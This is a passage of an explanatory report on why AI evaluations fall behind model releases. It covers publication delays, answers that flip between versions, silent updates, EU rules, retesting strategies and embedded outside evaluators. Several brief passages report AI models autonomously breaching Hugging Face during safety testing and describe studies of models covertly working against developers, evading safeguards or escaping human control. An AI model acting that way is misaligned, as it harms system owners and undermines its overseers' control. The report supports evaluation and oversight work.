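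with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 65%. So medical researchers do change models, but too slowly to keep the lag constant. The exact percentage depends on the starting point. In the first quarter of 2023, a single family accounted for 72% of all mentions of models, and taking only that quarter as the baseline raises the result to about 65%.

The list of releases behind these figures ends in 2025, so a study from spring 2026 that names Claude gets a lag of two quarters, even though Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February. The measured lag is therefore slightly too long at the end of the period.

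Randomised trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without a model, tested older models than most other studies. Only 84 of the 11,628 records were randomised trials, and 58 of them named a datable model. Half of those 58 tested a model at least seven quarters (21 months) old, while the median for preprints was one quarter. After adjustment for publication date, the model in a typical trial was 4.6 quarters older than those in other empirical studies, but a different statistical method gave a gap of 1.6 quarters, which could be due to chance.

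A given lag also matters more if people stop using models sooner. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 models through 108,514 papers that cite them and used an AI classifier to identify those that used a model as a research tool. The study defines a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stays above half its peak. For each year later that a model was released, it reached its peak 27% sooner and its lifespan was 23% shorter. At that rate, a model released three years after another has less than half its lifespan.

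The trend is probably real but may be less steep, because the data end in 2025 and a model from 2023 could not have a peak in its fourth year. When Trišović used only models with at least four years of data, the yearly drop in time to peak shrank from 27% to 18%. She estimates that models from 2023 peaked after about 18 months. A study whose model is 17 months old, the 2026 median, would appear at about the time other scientists start to abandon that model.

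### How much of the delay comes from peer review?

Queen and Zou (2026) published *The shelf life of LLM findings* directly on a website. In a blog post about their work, also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) argues that a few months in peer review would probably have made the findings out of date. Many researchers share this suspicion of journals, and Gabashvili's data can be used to check it.

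For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili knew when the journal had received the manuscript and could split the model age in two:

$$\text{age at publication} = \text{age at receipt} + \text{time from receipt to publication}$$

The median age of the models was 299 days when the journals received the articles, and the median time from receipt to publication was 137 days. In 77% of the articles, the time from the model's release to receipt was longer than the time from receipt to publication.

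The results for successor models are similar. Gabashvili could identify a successor for 538 articles, of which 494 (92%) appeared after its release. For 398 of those 494 (80.6%), the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript. If every journal had published on the day of receipt, the share of articles appearing after a successor's release would have fallen from 92% to 74% (398 of 538).

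These figures may understate how much journals delay publication, because the date of receipt comes from the journal that finally published the article. If two other journals spent eight months rejecting it first, those months count as time before receipt. Gabashvili also had dates of receipt for only a third of the journal articles.

The models in preprints had a median age of 218 days at posting. That is 81 days less than the median for journal articles at receipt, so the difference existed before the final journal handled the articles. After adjustment for year and source, the average difference was 109 days. But these were different studies by different people, and researchers who post preprints may prefer newer models. The difference also disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for more factors, including which model the study tested.

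### Old models by choice, or slow research?

The 299 days before receipt include at least the model's age when the team chose it and the time the team then took to collect data and write. Separating the two requires the date the team started using the model, which neither Gabashvili nor Bin Tareaf and colleagues had for most studies.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the choice of model is the main cause. They call a model family discontinued if its last release came before 2024, and 62% of the randomised trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. They reason that if trials were behind because they take long, trials of families still in development should be behind too. But those trials lagged only 0.02 quarters more than other empirical studies of such families.

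They acknowledge that there were only 22 such trials. The 95% confidence interval runs from half a quarter less to about half a quarter more, which would still rule out a large difference if the lag measured what it seems to. But their calculation of the lag hides slow research on current model families. For example, two trials could both begin in April 2023 with a model only weeks old and both appear at the end of 2024.

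| | Trial of GPT-3.5 | Trial of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the version used | Early 2023 | Early 2023 |
| Real model age at publication | 7 quarters | 7 quarters |
| Newest release in the family at publication | Early 2023 | Spring 2024 (GPT-4o) |
| Lag in the study | 7 quarters | 2 quarters |
| Status of the family | Discontinued | In development |

Both teams chose a new model and worked at the same speed, but the GPT-3.5 trial counts as having chosen a discontinued family, while the GPT-4 trial counts as nearly up to date. Neither team could have known in April 2023 which family would get more releases. The finding that trials of current families do not lag therefore almost follows from the formula, and the 62% may include many trials that lagged only because they were slow.

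The program also misidentifies some models. It counts the word "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, although the product of that name has run on many models since. A trial of GPT-4o whose abstract mentions only "ChatGPT" would appear to have tested a model from early 2023. As printed, the program's search pattern for GPT-4 also misses the common spelling "ChatGPT-4". Such mistakes are most likely for randomised trials, because only half of those that named a model gave details such as a version or an access date in the title or abstract, compared with 83% of comparative evaluations. Nobody has counted how many of the trials in the 62% are affected.

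Gabashvili's comparison of 607 studies gives better evidence that researchers choose older models. If slow research were the main reason for the models' age, studies that take more work should have older models when they reach a journal or preprint server. The median model age was 266 days for studies with basic methods, 297 for intermediate ones and 275 for complex ones, differences small enough to be chance. The sorting by complexity was provisional and relied partly on AI, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

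Scientists who use models as tools often pick very old ones. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, found that the average model was 3.3 years old when the study was published in linguistics and chemistry, and 6.0 years old in physics. Slow research and review are unlikely to explain six years on their own. Trišović and colleagues suggest that scientists avoid the largest new models because of cost and technical difficulty. A physicist who needs a model to sort images also has little reason to want the latest one, whereas someone evaluating models for a hospital usually does.

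The evidence suggests that review at the final journal accounts for the smaller part of the delay. It is unknown how much of the rest comes from choosing old models and how much from slow research, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues' figures don't separate the two. These causes have different remedies. A team that would have chosen an old model can easily start with a newer one, but if trials take two years whatever the model, only a different design would help, such as the one Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest, in which researchers can replace the model during the trial. Gabashvili asks researchers to report the date on which they last ran the model, which would at least separate the time spent on testing from the time spent on writing and review.

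### Does a newer model make an old result wrong?

An earlier result may still hold after a successor is released, because the newer model may have the same weakness. Gabashvili did not check whether the successors did better on the same tasks. Queen and Zou came closer to such a check by taking 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeating the tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend to estimate how much of each effect remained at the end of that period.

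By their count, 22 of the findings had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Another 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger. In 2023, for example, 55% of the sources that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist, but the recent models rarely invented any when given the same prompts. The expired findings were mostly failures of ability like this one, while those that lasted had more to do with preferences and judgement. One of the three that grew stronger was the tendency of judge models to favour their own output, which is a problem for evaluators who rely on them.

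Famous findings are not a random sample. Researchers may cite a failure widely because it is striking, and developers may work on it for the same reason, so the share of ordinary results that go out of date could be lower. Still, 39 of 50 is high enough that readers should not assume an old failure rate applies to a new model.

The Oxford study falls somewhere in between. GPT-5.2 may have more medical knowledge than GPT-4o, but the main problem was how people asked their questions, and a newer model helps only if it handles incomplete questions better. Someone has to repeat the study to find out whether it does. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that such independent research remains necessary because the only other checks on AI development are inside the companies.

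### Mostly medicine and mostly text

About 77% of the publications in Gabashvili's count concern health, and the other two counts of tested models cover only medicine. Medical researchers often need ethical approval and publish in journals, while computer scientists often post preprints, so models in other fields may be newer when the studies appear. Trišović's figures cover all of science but describe the use of models, not tests of them.

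None of these counts gives a separate age for studies of multimodal models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched for "vision-language model" and "multimodal model", among other terms, and tracked multimodality as a theme, but did not calculate a lag for it. Trišović's 62 models include at least five that accept images as input, among them LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Trišović and colleagues report that multimodal models made up 8.4% of scientific use, but give the age of models only by field.

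The delay could be longer or shorter for multimodal studies. Pictures, sound and video often need human raters, and Gabashvili found that the median model age was 315 days in studies with human assessment, compared with 261 in automated ones. That difference could be due to chance, because only 60 studies clearly used human assessment. But preprints can appear quickly. The Stanford study that removed images from medical tests appeared in March 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.5, which was then about four months old. Gabashvili's data set is public, so someone could label each study by modality to find out which effect is larger.

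## What has to be tested again when a model or one of its modules changes?

Suppose the bus stop assistant answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly. Its developer replaces the image encoder with a better one, and the assistant now answers 84 correctly. It could have reached 84 by getting some of the original 80 wrong and more than four of the other 20 right, as the table shows.

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
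|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the change | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Wrong before the change | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The assistant improved on nine questions and got worse on five. Researchers call the five "negative flips". They make up 5% of all the questions, but someone who relied on the old version's correct answers has lost a larger share of them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use this larger figure, the negative flip rate:

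$$\text{NFR} = P(\text{new version wrong} \mid \text{old version right}) = \frac{5}{80} = 6.25\%$$

When average accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, there can be anywhere from 0 to 16 negative flips (questions the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) per 100 questions. To count them, an evaluator has to give both versions the same questions and compare the answers one by one.

A better encoder can make some answers worse because the developer fitted the rest of the system to the old one. For example, the old encoder may have blurred the timetable's footnote about school holidays. If the new one captures it clearly, the language model, which rarely received such footnotes before, may then apply it to ordinary Sundays and give a wrong answer to a question it used to get right.

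Two encoders can also represent the same picture in incompatible ways. An image search, for example, compares a new query's vector with millions of stored vectors produced by an encoder. Ricci, Biondi and Pernici (2026), in *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations*, explain that vectors from separately trained encoders usually can't be compared directly, so replacing the encoder normally means recomputing every stored vector. Rotating the new vectors to line up with the old ones helps, but some mismatch remains.

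### Swapping only the language model

Developers often change several modules at once when they release a new version. In *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs*, Horawalavithana, Phillips and colleagues (2026) changed only the language model. They built three image-reading models, using Llama 1, 2 and 3, that started from the same image encoder and had the same training data and training method. Training also adjusted the encoder, so its three copies may have ended up different.

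Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 3 raised the score on questions about everyday scenes from 61.8% to 65.6%, but lowered it on science questions from 71.8% to 68.4%. Descriptions of geological images hardly improved, probably because they depended mostly on the encoder. But the score for giving the coordinates of the place shown rose from 0% to 76.5%. The older versions had written the names of cities and states instead.

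The scene questions had the most reversals. The correlation between Llama 1's and Llama 3's scores on these questions was −0.27, so each model tended to succeed where the other failed. If every answer had been simply right or wrong, about 27% of the questions would have gone from right to wrong and 31% from wrong to right, for a net gain of under four points. These shares are rough because the real scoring gave partial credit. A negative correlation is unusual, because hard questions tend to be hard for every model. Horawalavithana and colleagues think Llama 3 uses the image differently. Another possibility is that the models lean towards different answers, for example one towards "yes" and the other towards "no".

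### Reversals between released versions

Microsoft's *EUREKA* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early measurement of reversals in commercial models. It compared successive versions on several tests, including the image questions of MMMU, and counted "progress" and "regress" as shares of all questions. For the bus stop assistant, these would be 9% and 5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better overall than Claude 3 Opus in all six of MMMU's disciplines, but regress ranged from about 5% to 15% across them. GPT-4o's average was only 0.4 points above GPT-4 Turbo's because progress and regress nearly cancelled out.

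Some of these flips would have happened without an update. Balachandran and colleagues ran 150 MMMU questions three times on each model, with settings meant to minimise random variation. The results still differed between runs on 5.3% of the questions for Claude 3 Opus and 26% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

When three right-or-wrong results for a question disagree, two of the three possible pairs differ. Two runs of Claude 3 Opus would therefore differ on about 3.6% of the questions, and about half of those, or 1.8% of all questions, would flip from right to wrong. The right-to-wrong rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 2.2%, so chance explains only a small part of the regression between the two models. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate is almost 9%, more than the 5% in the bus stop example. An evaluator therefore has to run the old version at least twice before attributing negative flips to an update.

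Newer models can still do much worse than their predecessors on some tasks. Pu (2026) tested 11 models in *GestaltBench* on pictures with a hidden target, such as an animal made of typed symbols. GPT-5.1 recognised 22.3% of the targets on average, but its successor GPT-5.5 recognised only 15.6%. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on ordinary pictures of animals (79.9% against 78.6%). On the 321 animals made of symbols, the score fell from 44.6% to 0.9%, so at least 43.6% of those pictures must be negative flips, which GPT-5.1 recognised and GPT-5.5 did not. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 2.9 points higher on average than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 33 points lower on mirrored sentences.

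These puzzles are unusual, and results on them may not carry over well to timetables. Results are better on more practical material. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) reports that, in tests of chart reading, GPT-5.2 beat GPT-4 on all but three question types and Gemini 3 beat its predecessor on all but two.

Safety can get worse too. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of models from four developers on the same 726 harmful prompts, half of them with images. GPT-5 gave harmful responses more often than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often than Claude Sonnet 3.5, but Pixtral Large gave them less often than Pixtral 12B. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often. Some of the raters changed between the two rounds, which may account for some of the difference. None of these comparisons covers sound or video.

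### The same name, a different system

A system can also change while keeping the same name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users see but that the provider does not disclose. The change may be in the model's weights, or in the filters, system prompt, tools or routing around the model.

Even a disclosed change can be easy to miss. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while changing the model behind it across ten releases. It listed these releases in its release notes, but if a study gives the name without a date, readers cannot tell which model it tested.

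Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine developers. All nine offer some form of versioned name, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one covered by the developer's safety evaluation. Anthropic came closest, by naming a fixed version in its evaluation documents. Full verification is technically possible, at least for a model's files. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a content hash, a code that is computed from the files and changes if they change.

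This shows what companies disclose, not how often they change their models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap test for detecting changes. The researchers sent the same very short prompts every hour and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens, which can shift even when the visible answer doesn't. The test cost about 14 cents a year per API endpoint, which let them monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months. They found likely changes at most of the providers but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method works only if the provider reveals these probabilities, and it cannot show whether a change matters to users.

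There is one reported exception for OpenAI. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a dated version of GPT-4o judged other AI agents. The effect under study was strong in eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in eight repeats in June. The researchers consider an unannounced update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in their software could also produce eight exact zeros.

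Undated model names are riskier than dated ones. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same undated name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A change in routing can change a system's score even when every model stays the same. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) notes that OpenAI described GPT-5 as several models behind a constantly updated router. Suppose a router sends 70% of timetable questions to a model that gets 90% right and the rest to a cheaper one that gets 70% right. The system scores $0.7 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 70 = 84\%$. If the operator changes the split to half and half, the score drops to 80%.

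A new filter can change many outcomes while the overall refusal rate barely moves. Imagine that, out of 1,000 requests, it blocks 20 that the old filter allowed and allows 30 that the old one blocked. The refusal rate falls by just one percentage point, but 50 users get a different outcome. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring this directly:

$$D_{t,t+1} = P\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, such as answering or refusing. In the example, $D$ is 5%. A change may be an improvement, so somebody should inspect the requests counted in $D$. An answer that changes from right to wrong is not counted, because both versions answered.

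### Which conclusions go out of date first?

A change in the model affects some conclusions more than others. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, uses the term "claim currency" for how well a conclusion is still supported after the model or its surroundings have changed. It remains true that GPT-4o reached a certain score in September 2024, but the claim that "AI models" reach that score may stop being true with the next release. Iacono sorts claims into four groups.

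| Kind of claim | Examples | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | Accuracy, leaderboard position, "AI cannot do this" | Fast, after a major successor |
| Behaviour of a product | Refusals, routing, speed, cost | Fast, after a change to the product or its rules |
| Patterns of error | Types of mistake, effects of wording | Varies, because a pattern can outlast a score |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, workflow | Often more slowly |

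Iacono presents this as a proposal and has not tested it. When Queen and Zou retested 50 older findings, the results fit the proposal fairly well, since most of the expired findings concerned failures of ability. METR's experiment with programmers is a counterexample, since it measured an effect on people's work but went out of date within months. A study of trust in a voice assistant might go out of date just as quickly if the developer gave the assistant a new voice.

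Iacono examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. In 35 of them, at least one model family tested had a newer release by the time the study was published. Only seven studies identified the exact version tested, and only three clearly repeated some or all of their tests on a successor. Another added a newer model late as an extra check. Iacono picked the studies by hand for variety and coded them alone, and all 40 included an OpenAI model, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field.

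When a claim is both important and likely to change, Iacono suggests a "sentinel bridge", a small set of cases chosen in advance to rerun on the successor. The set should include difficult cases, serious failures and cases close to a threshold. He does not recommend repeating every study after every release. However, nobody has yet shown that such a set predicts the result of a full rerun.

### What do the EU's rules require after an update?

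Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice accept that testing continues after release. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle" for models that pose systemic risks. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the European Commission's AI Act guidelines count that lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run. Developers must also keep their technical documentation current.

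According to the law firm Orrick's summary of the guidelines, *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original developer does to the model after that point is part of the same lifecycle and never creates a new model. Two products with different version numbers can therefore count as one model if they come from the same pre-training run. The developer's duties continue, but a new version number alone does not restart them.

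According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. A bus company that fine-tunes Gemma 4 on its timetables would use far less. But computing power doesn't measure how much a model's behaviour has changed, and a short round of training may be enough to make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

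The Code lets developers rely on an earlier model in some cases. Signatories normally have to arrange independent outside evaluations, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an exemption for a model that the developer can show to be "similarly safe" to one that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark results. Another exemption applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers also don't have to publish summaries of their safety documents for models that are "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

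This makes sense for a cheaper variant of a model that outsiders have already tested. But similar benchmark results are weak evidence of similar behaviour. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on ordinary pictures of animals but differed by more than 40 points on animals made of symbols. Ability scores also would not have shown the drop in refusals between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Abraham and Bucknall criticise the rules for using terms such as "material change" without saying what behaviour would count. They also point out that the duties apply mainly to the model, although many updates affect the filters, prompts and routing around it. They propose three triggers: a large shift in abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in answers would require new documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or router would require disclosure within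 a fixed time. Developers could still tune a model to the prompts used to measure drift, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing those prompts regularly or keeping some secret.

### Retest everything, or only what changed?

Full retesting is safer but often takes too long. Testing all 15 input combinations of text, images, sound and video takes 27.5 days by the earlier estimate, which is longer than the last two gaps between Gemini Flash versions in 2026 (23 and 20 days).

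If only the image encoder has changed, whether it is safe to test only requests with images depends on which weights the developer changed and where the encoder sits in the system. Eight of the 15 combinations include an image. Skipping the other seven, at a day and a half each, would cut the testing time to 17 days.

| Change | What it can affect | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New image encoder, language model frozen | Any request with an image | The 8 combinations with images |
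| New image encoder, language model retrained | Any request | All 15 combinations |
| New filter that only withholds finished answers | Which answers users receive | The filter, on stored answers |
| New filter that passes requests to another model | Which answers users receive, and the substitute's answers | The filter and the substitute model |
| New router or system prompt | Any request | A sample of every combination |

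Retraining the language model makes a large difference to what has to be tested again. For example, an evaluator who retested only the image functions of the unified model Bagel would have missed its weaker refusals of requests for harmful text.

Because modules interact, approving several small changes one at a time is also risky. *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders* (2025) reports that a model with four image encoders scored 71.9 on reading text and charts. Switching off the SigLIP encoder lowered the score by 19 points, and switching off the DINO encoder lowered it by one. Switching off both lowered it by 62 points, about three times the sum of the separate losses. Replacing an encoder is less drastic than switching it off, but two replacements that each pass their own test could still fail together.

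A small general sample can catch problems that a narrow retest misses. The bus stop assistant's negative flip rate is 6.25%, so if $n$ questions are chosen at random from those it answered correctly before the change, the chance that at least one has flipped is $1 - 0.9375^n$, which passes 95% at 47 questions. But such a sample may show only that something has gone wrong, and finding out which kinds of question are affected takes many more questions.

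Evaluators could save work if they knew in advance which answers were likely to flip. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's internal state, in five updates of open text models. No single sign worked for every task and update. On multiple-choice questions, flips were concentrated where the old model had been unsure. On one of the two programming tests, the old model's confidence was almost no help in predicting flips, although that test had only 10 to 17 flips per update. A sentinel set of difficult cases may therefore work for short answers but miss many flips in longer ones. Most of these signs also require access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

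Outside evaluators seldom know which row of the table applies, so the cautious choice is to test all 15 combinations. If the developer confirmed that it had replaced only the image encoder, evaluators could finish ten and a half days sooner.

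## Which ways of evaluating can keep up with new releases?

In the simple model with random releases, the chance that a model is still the latest when its evaluation ends depends only on the ratio of the evaluation's length to the average gap between releases. With a 60-day gap, a 28-day evaluation has a 63% chance. Either halving the evaluation to 14 days or doubling the gap to 120 days raises that to 79%. Evaluators can also start before the release, or accept that they will finish late and make the result easier to update. Each option has drawbacks, and most do little to help evaluate combinations of modalities.

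### Fewer questions, newer questions

The simplest way to save time is to ask fewer questions. MMGist's filters removed more than two thirds of its image questions and barely changed the ranking of the models. If the remaining questions take as long on average as the removed ones, running one medium-sized model on them would take about 240 hours of GPU time instead of 775.

But rankings depend on average scores, and a dangerous failure can be too rare to move an average. Suppose an assistant tells someone to drink bleach once in every 10,000 requests. That lowers its score by a hundredth of a percentage point. The chance that $n$ random tests all miss the failure is

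$$P(\text{missed}) = (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

If an assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10,000 requests, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 tests. If the assistant handles a million requests a day, about 100 people a day get the dangerous answer in the meantime.

Dropping the easy questions adds to the problem, because a question that nearly every model gets right is useless for ranking but good for noticing when a new version has got worse at something basic. An evaluator could use a short test for rankings and keep a separate list of serious failures to rerun in full every time, much like Iacono's sentinel set, although the list can only contain failures that somebody has already thought of.

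Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions deals with saturation and memorisation. According to Axios, Cisco built an internal benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them. Fresh questions can be hard to get. Chris Canal's company was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, but to make one it would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for details of unknown software flaws. One AI company told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which could mean probing systems whose owners never agreed to a test.

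Scores on new questions also can't be compared directly with scores on old ones. If the old version of a model got 80% on the spring questions and the new version gets 84% on the autumn questions, the autumn questions may just be easier. To compare the versions, the evaluator has to run the old one on the autumn questions too, which doubles the running time and is impossible once the developer has withdrawn it.

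### Letting models write and mark the tests

Automatic scoring is cheap. Lee and colleagues at NAVER estimated that scoring all 129,626 answers from 32 tests of text, images, sound and video once would cost about $324 with GPT-5.5 as the judge and $49 with GPT-5.4-mini. A person spending 30 seconds on each answer would need about 1,080 hours.

Judging the 31,260 answers about videos cost only $25 of the $324, because the judge is given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the video. This works when the model answers in text and a reference answer already exists. Neither is true of generated videos, which take people longest to rate, so the savings don't extend to them.

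Judge models also make mistakes, and those mistakes can hide real changes. NAVER's own small verifier is right about 85% of the time. Suppose it is equally reliable on right and wrong answers. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, the measured accuracy is then

$$0.85\,a + 0.15\,(1-a) = 0.15 + 0.7\,a$$

If a judge mislabels 15% of both right and wrong answers, an improvement from 80% to 84% is measured as a rise from 71% to 73.8%, which understates the gain by almost a third. False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. Among 10,000 answers with one dangerous one, the same judge would flag about 1,500 harmless answers, and someone would have to read them all to find the dangerous one, assuming the judge had flagged it.

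Models can also write tests, as Anthropic's AI investigators do when they improvise thousands of conversations. Models that write tests have a similar weakness to models that mark them. A model that doesn't see why a harmless question and a photo of bleach are dangerous together is unlikely to think of testing that pair.

### Trials that outlast their model

Researchers can't complete a medical trial in two weeks. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that a trial takes one to two years from design to publication, while developers replace model families every six to nine months. The group proposes that researchers could commit to the newest model available when they register the trial plan and adapt from there, or treat the model as a replaceable part.

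In the second design, researchers would randomly assign patients to an assistant or to usual care, and change the model inside the assistant on planned dates. The trial then answers a question that still matters after a model is replaced, such as whether patients with an assistant make better decisions. The researchers have to record which version each patient used. CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for trials of AI, already lists the version among the details to report.

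Changing the model during a trial makes the results for each version less precise. If 600 patients use an AI assistant and researchers change the model twice, so that 200 patients use each version, the margin of error for a single version is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, times as wide as for all 600. If the first two versions improve patients' decisions by 10 percentage points and the third makes them worse by 5, the average is still a gain of 5 points, but a hospital that bought the assistant at the end of the trial would get the harmful version. Averaging makes even less sense when a new version adds voice or camera input, because that changes the treatment itself.

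### Publishing in versions

Gabashvili suggests releasing results earlier and in versions, like software. Earlier release alone would help only a little. In the quarter of journal articles with the oldest models, the models were on average 732 days old when the journal received the manuscript and 939 days old at publication. Posting those articles at submission would have made the results available about 207 days earlier, when the models were already about two years old.

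Publishing updated versions could help more, because a team can keep its questions and scoring, run them on a model's successor and publish only what changed. A few researchers may already be adding newer models during peer review. In 11 of the 556 articles with a known date of receipt, the newest model came out after the journal had received the manuscript. OmniEvaluator, the NAVER toolkit, makes reruns easier by saving every setting with the score.

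When an evaluation is published in successive versions, readers lose some of the protection of review, and a hospital may keep citing version 1 after version 3 has reversed its conclusion. Rerunning the evaluation is also quick only if the scoring is automatic, because if three experts have to watch every clip, version 2 takes almost as long as version 1.

### Testing before the model is finished

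Documented testing windows are often a week or two, so evaluators can get more time by starting during training. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outsiders early checkpoints since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also makes Marius Hobbhahn's argument that harm can begin before release, and argues that many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model.

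Its main example is a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had carried out the breach autonomously during safety testing. A test of the finished model could not have prevented this, but early testing also has risks, since the breach happened during a test. Lawrence Chan told Axios that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

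An early checkpoint may also differ a lot from the release, so evaluators still have to check which results apply to the released version. The filters, router and system prompt around the model may not exist yet, so early tests cannot show how the complete product behaves. If the developer adds image or sound output late, as OpenAI did between phases of testing GPT-4o, the early results don't cover that output.

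Evaluators can also set their own schedule instead of following releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, with access to the most capable models each used internally at the time. A model launched the following week does not invalidate such an assessment, but a buyer may find nothing specific in it about a particular model.

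### Evaluators inside the company

Early access works best if evaluators don't have to ask for every checkpoint. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a six-person METR team "employee-like access". The team works on site with company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. However, Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

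METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had been working with Anthropic's internal data since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, and that Anthropic did not pay for it. Anthropic's main releases were 29 days apart on average in the first half of 2026, so at that pace two or three would have come out during those eleven weeks. This did no harm because the assessment was about the company rather than one model.

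Readers have to take much of METR's result on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

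An earlier kind of agreement seemed stricter but led to fewer redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, and Anthropic removed nothing. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report. Evaluators with deeper access see more that a company wants to keep secret, so a right to publish does not guarantee that outsiders can check the evidence.

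OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreements differ in scope and in some of their terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports. Statements by staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
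| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks. No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

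Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits publicly an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a similar right. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will report which requests it made and which OpenAI refused. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a finding about an internal model can reach people with power over the company, though not the public.

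Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Other critics doubt the idea of an outside auditor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, the organisation is small, and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. Anthropic had compared the role to a bank supervisor's, but a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank's permission. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that there is little for an auditor to verify yet, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She would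 rather have the evidence in public, where other researchers can argue about it.

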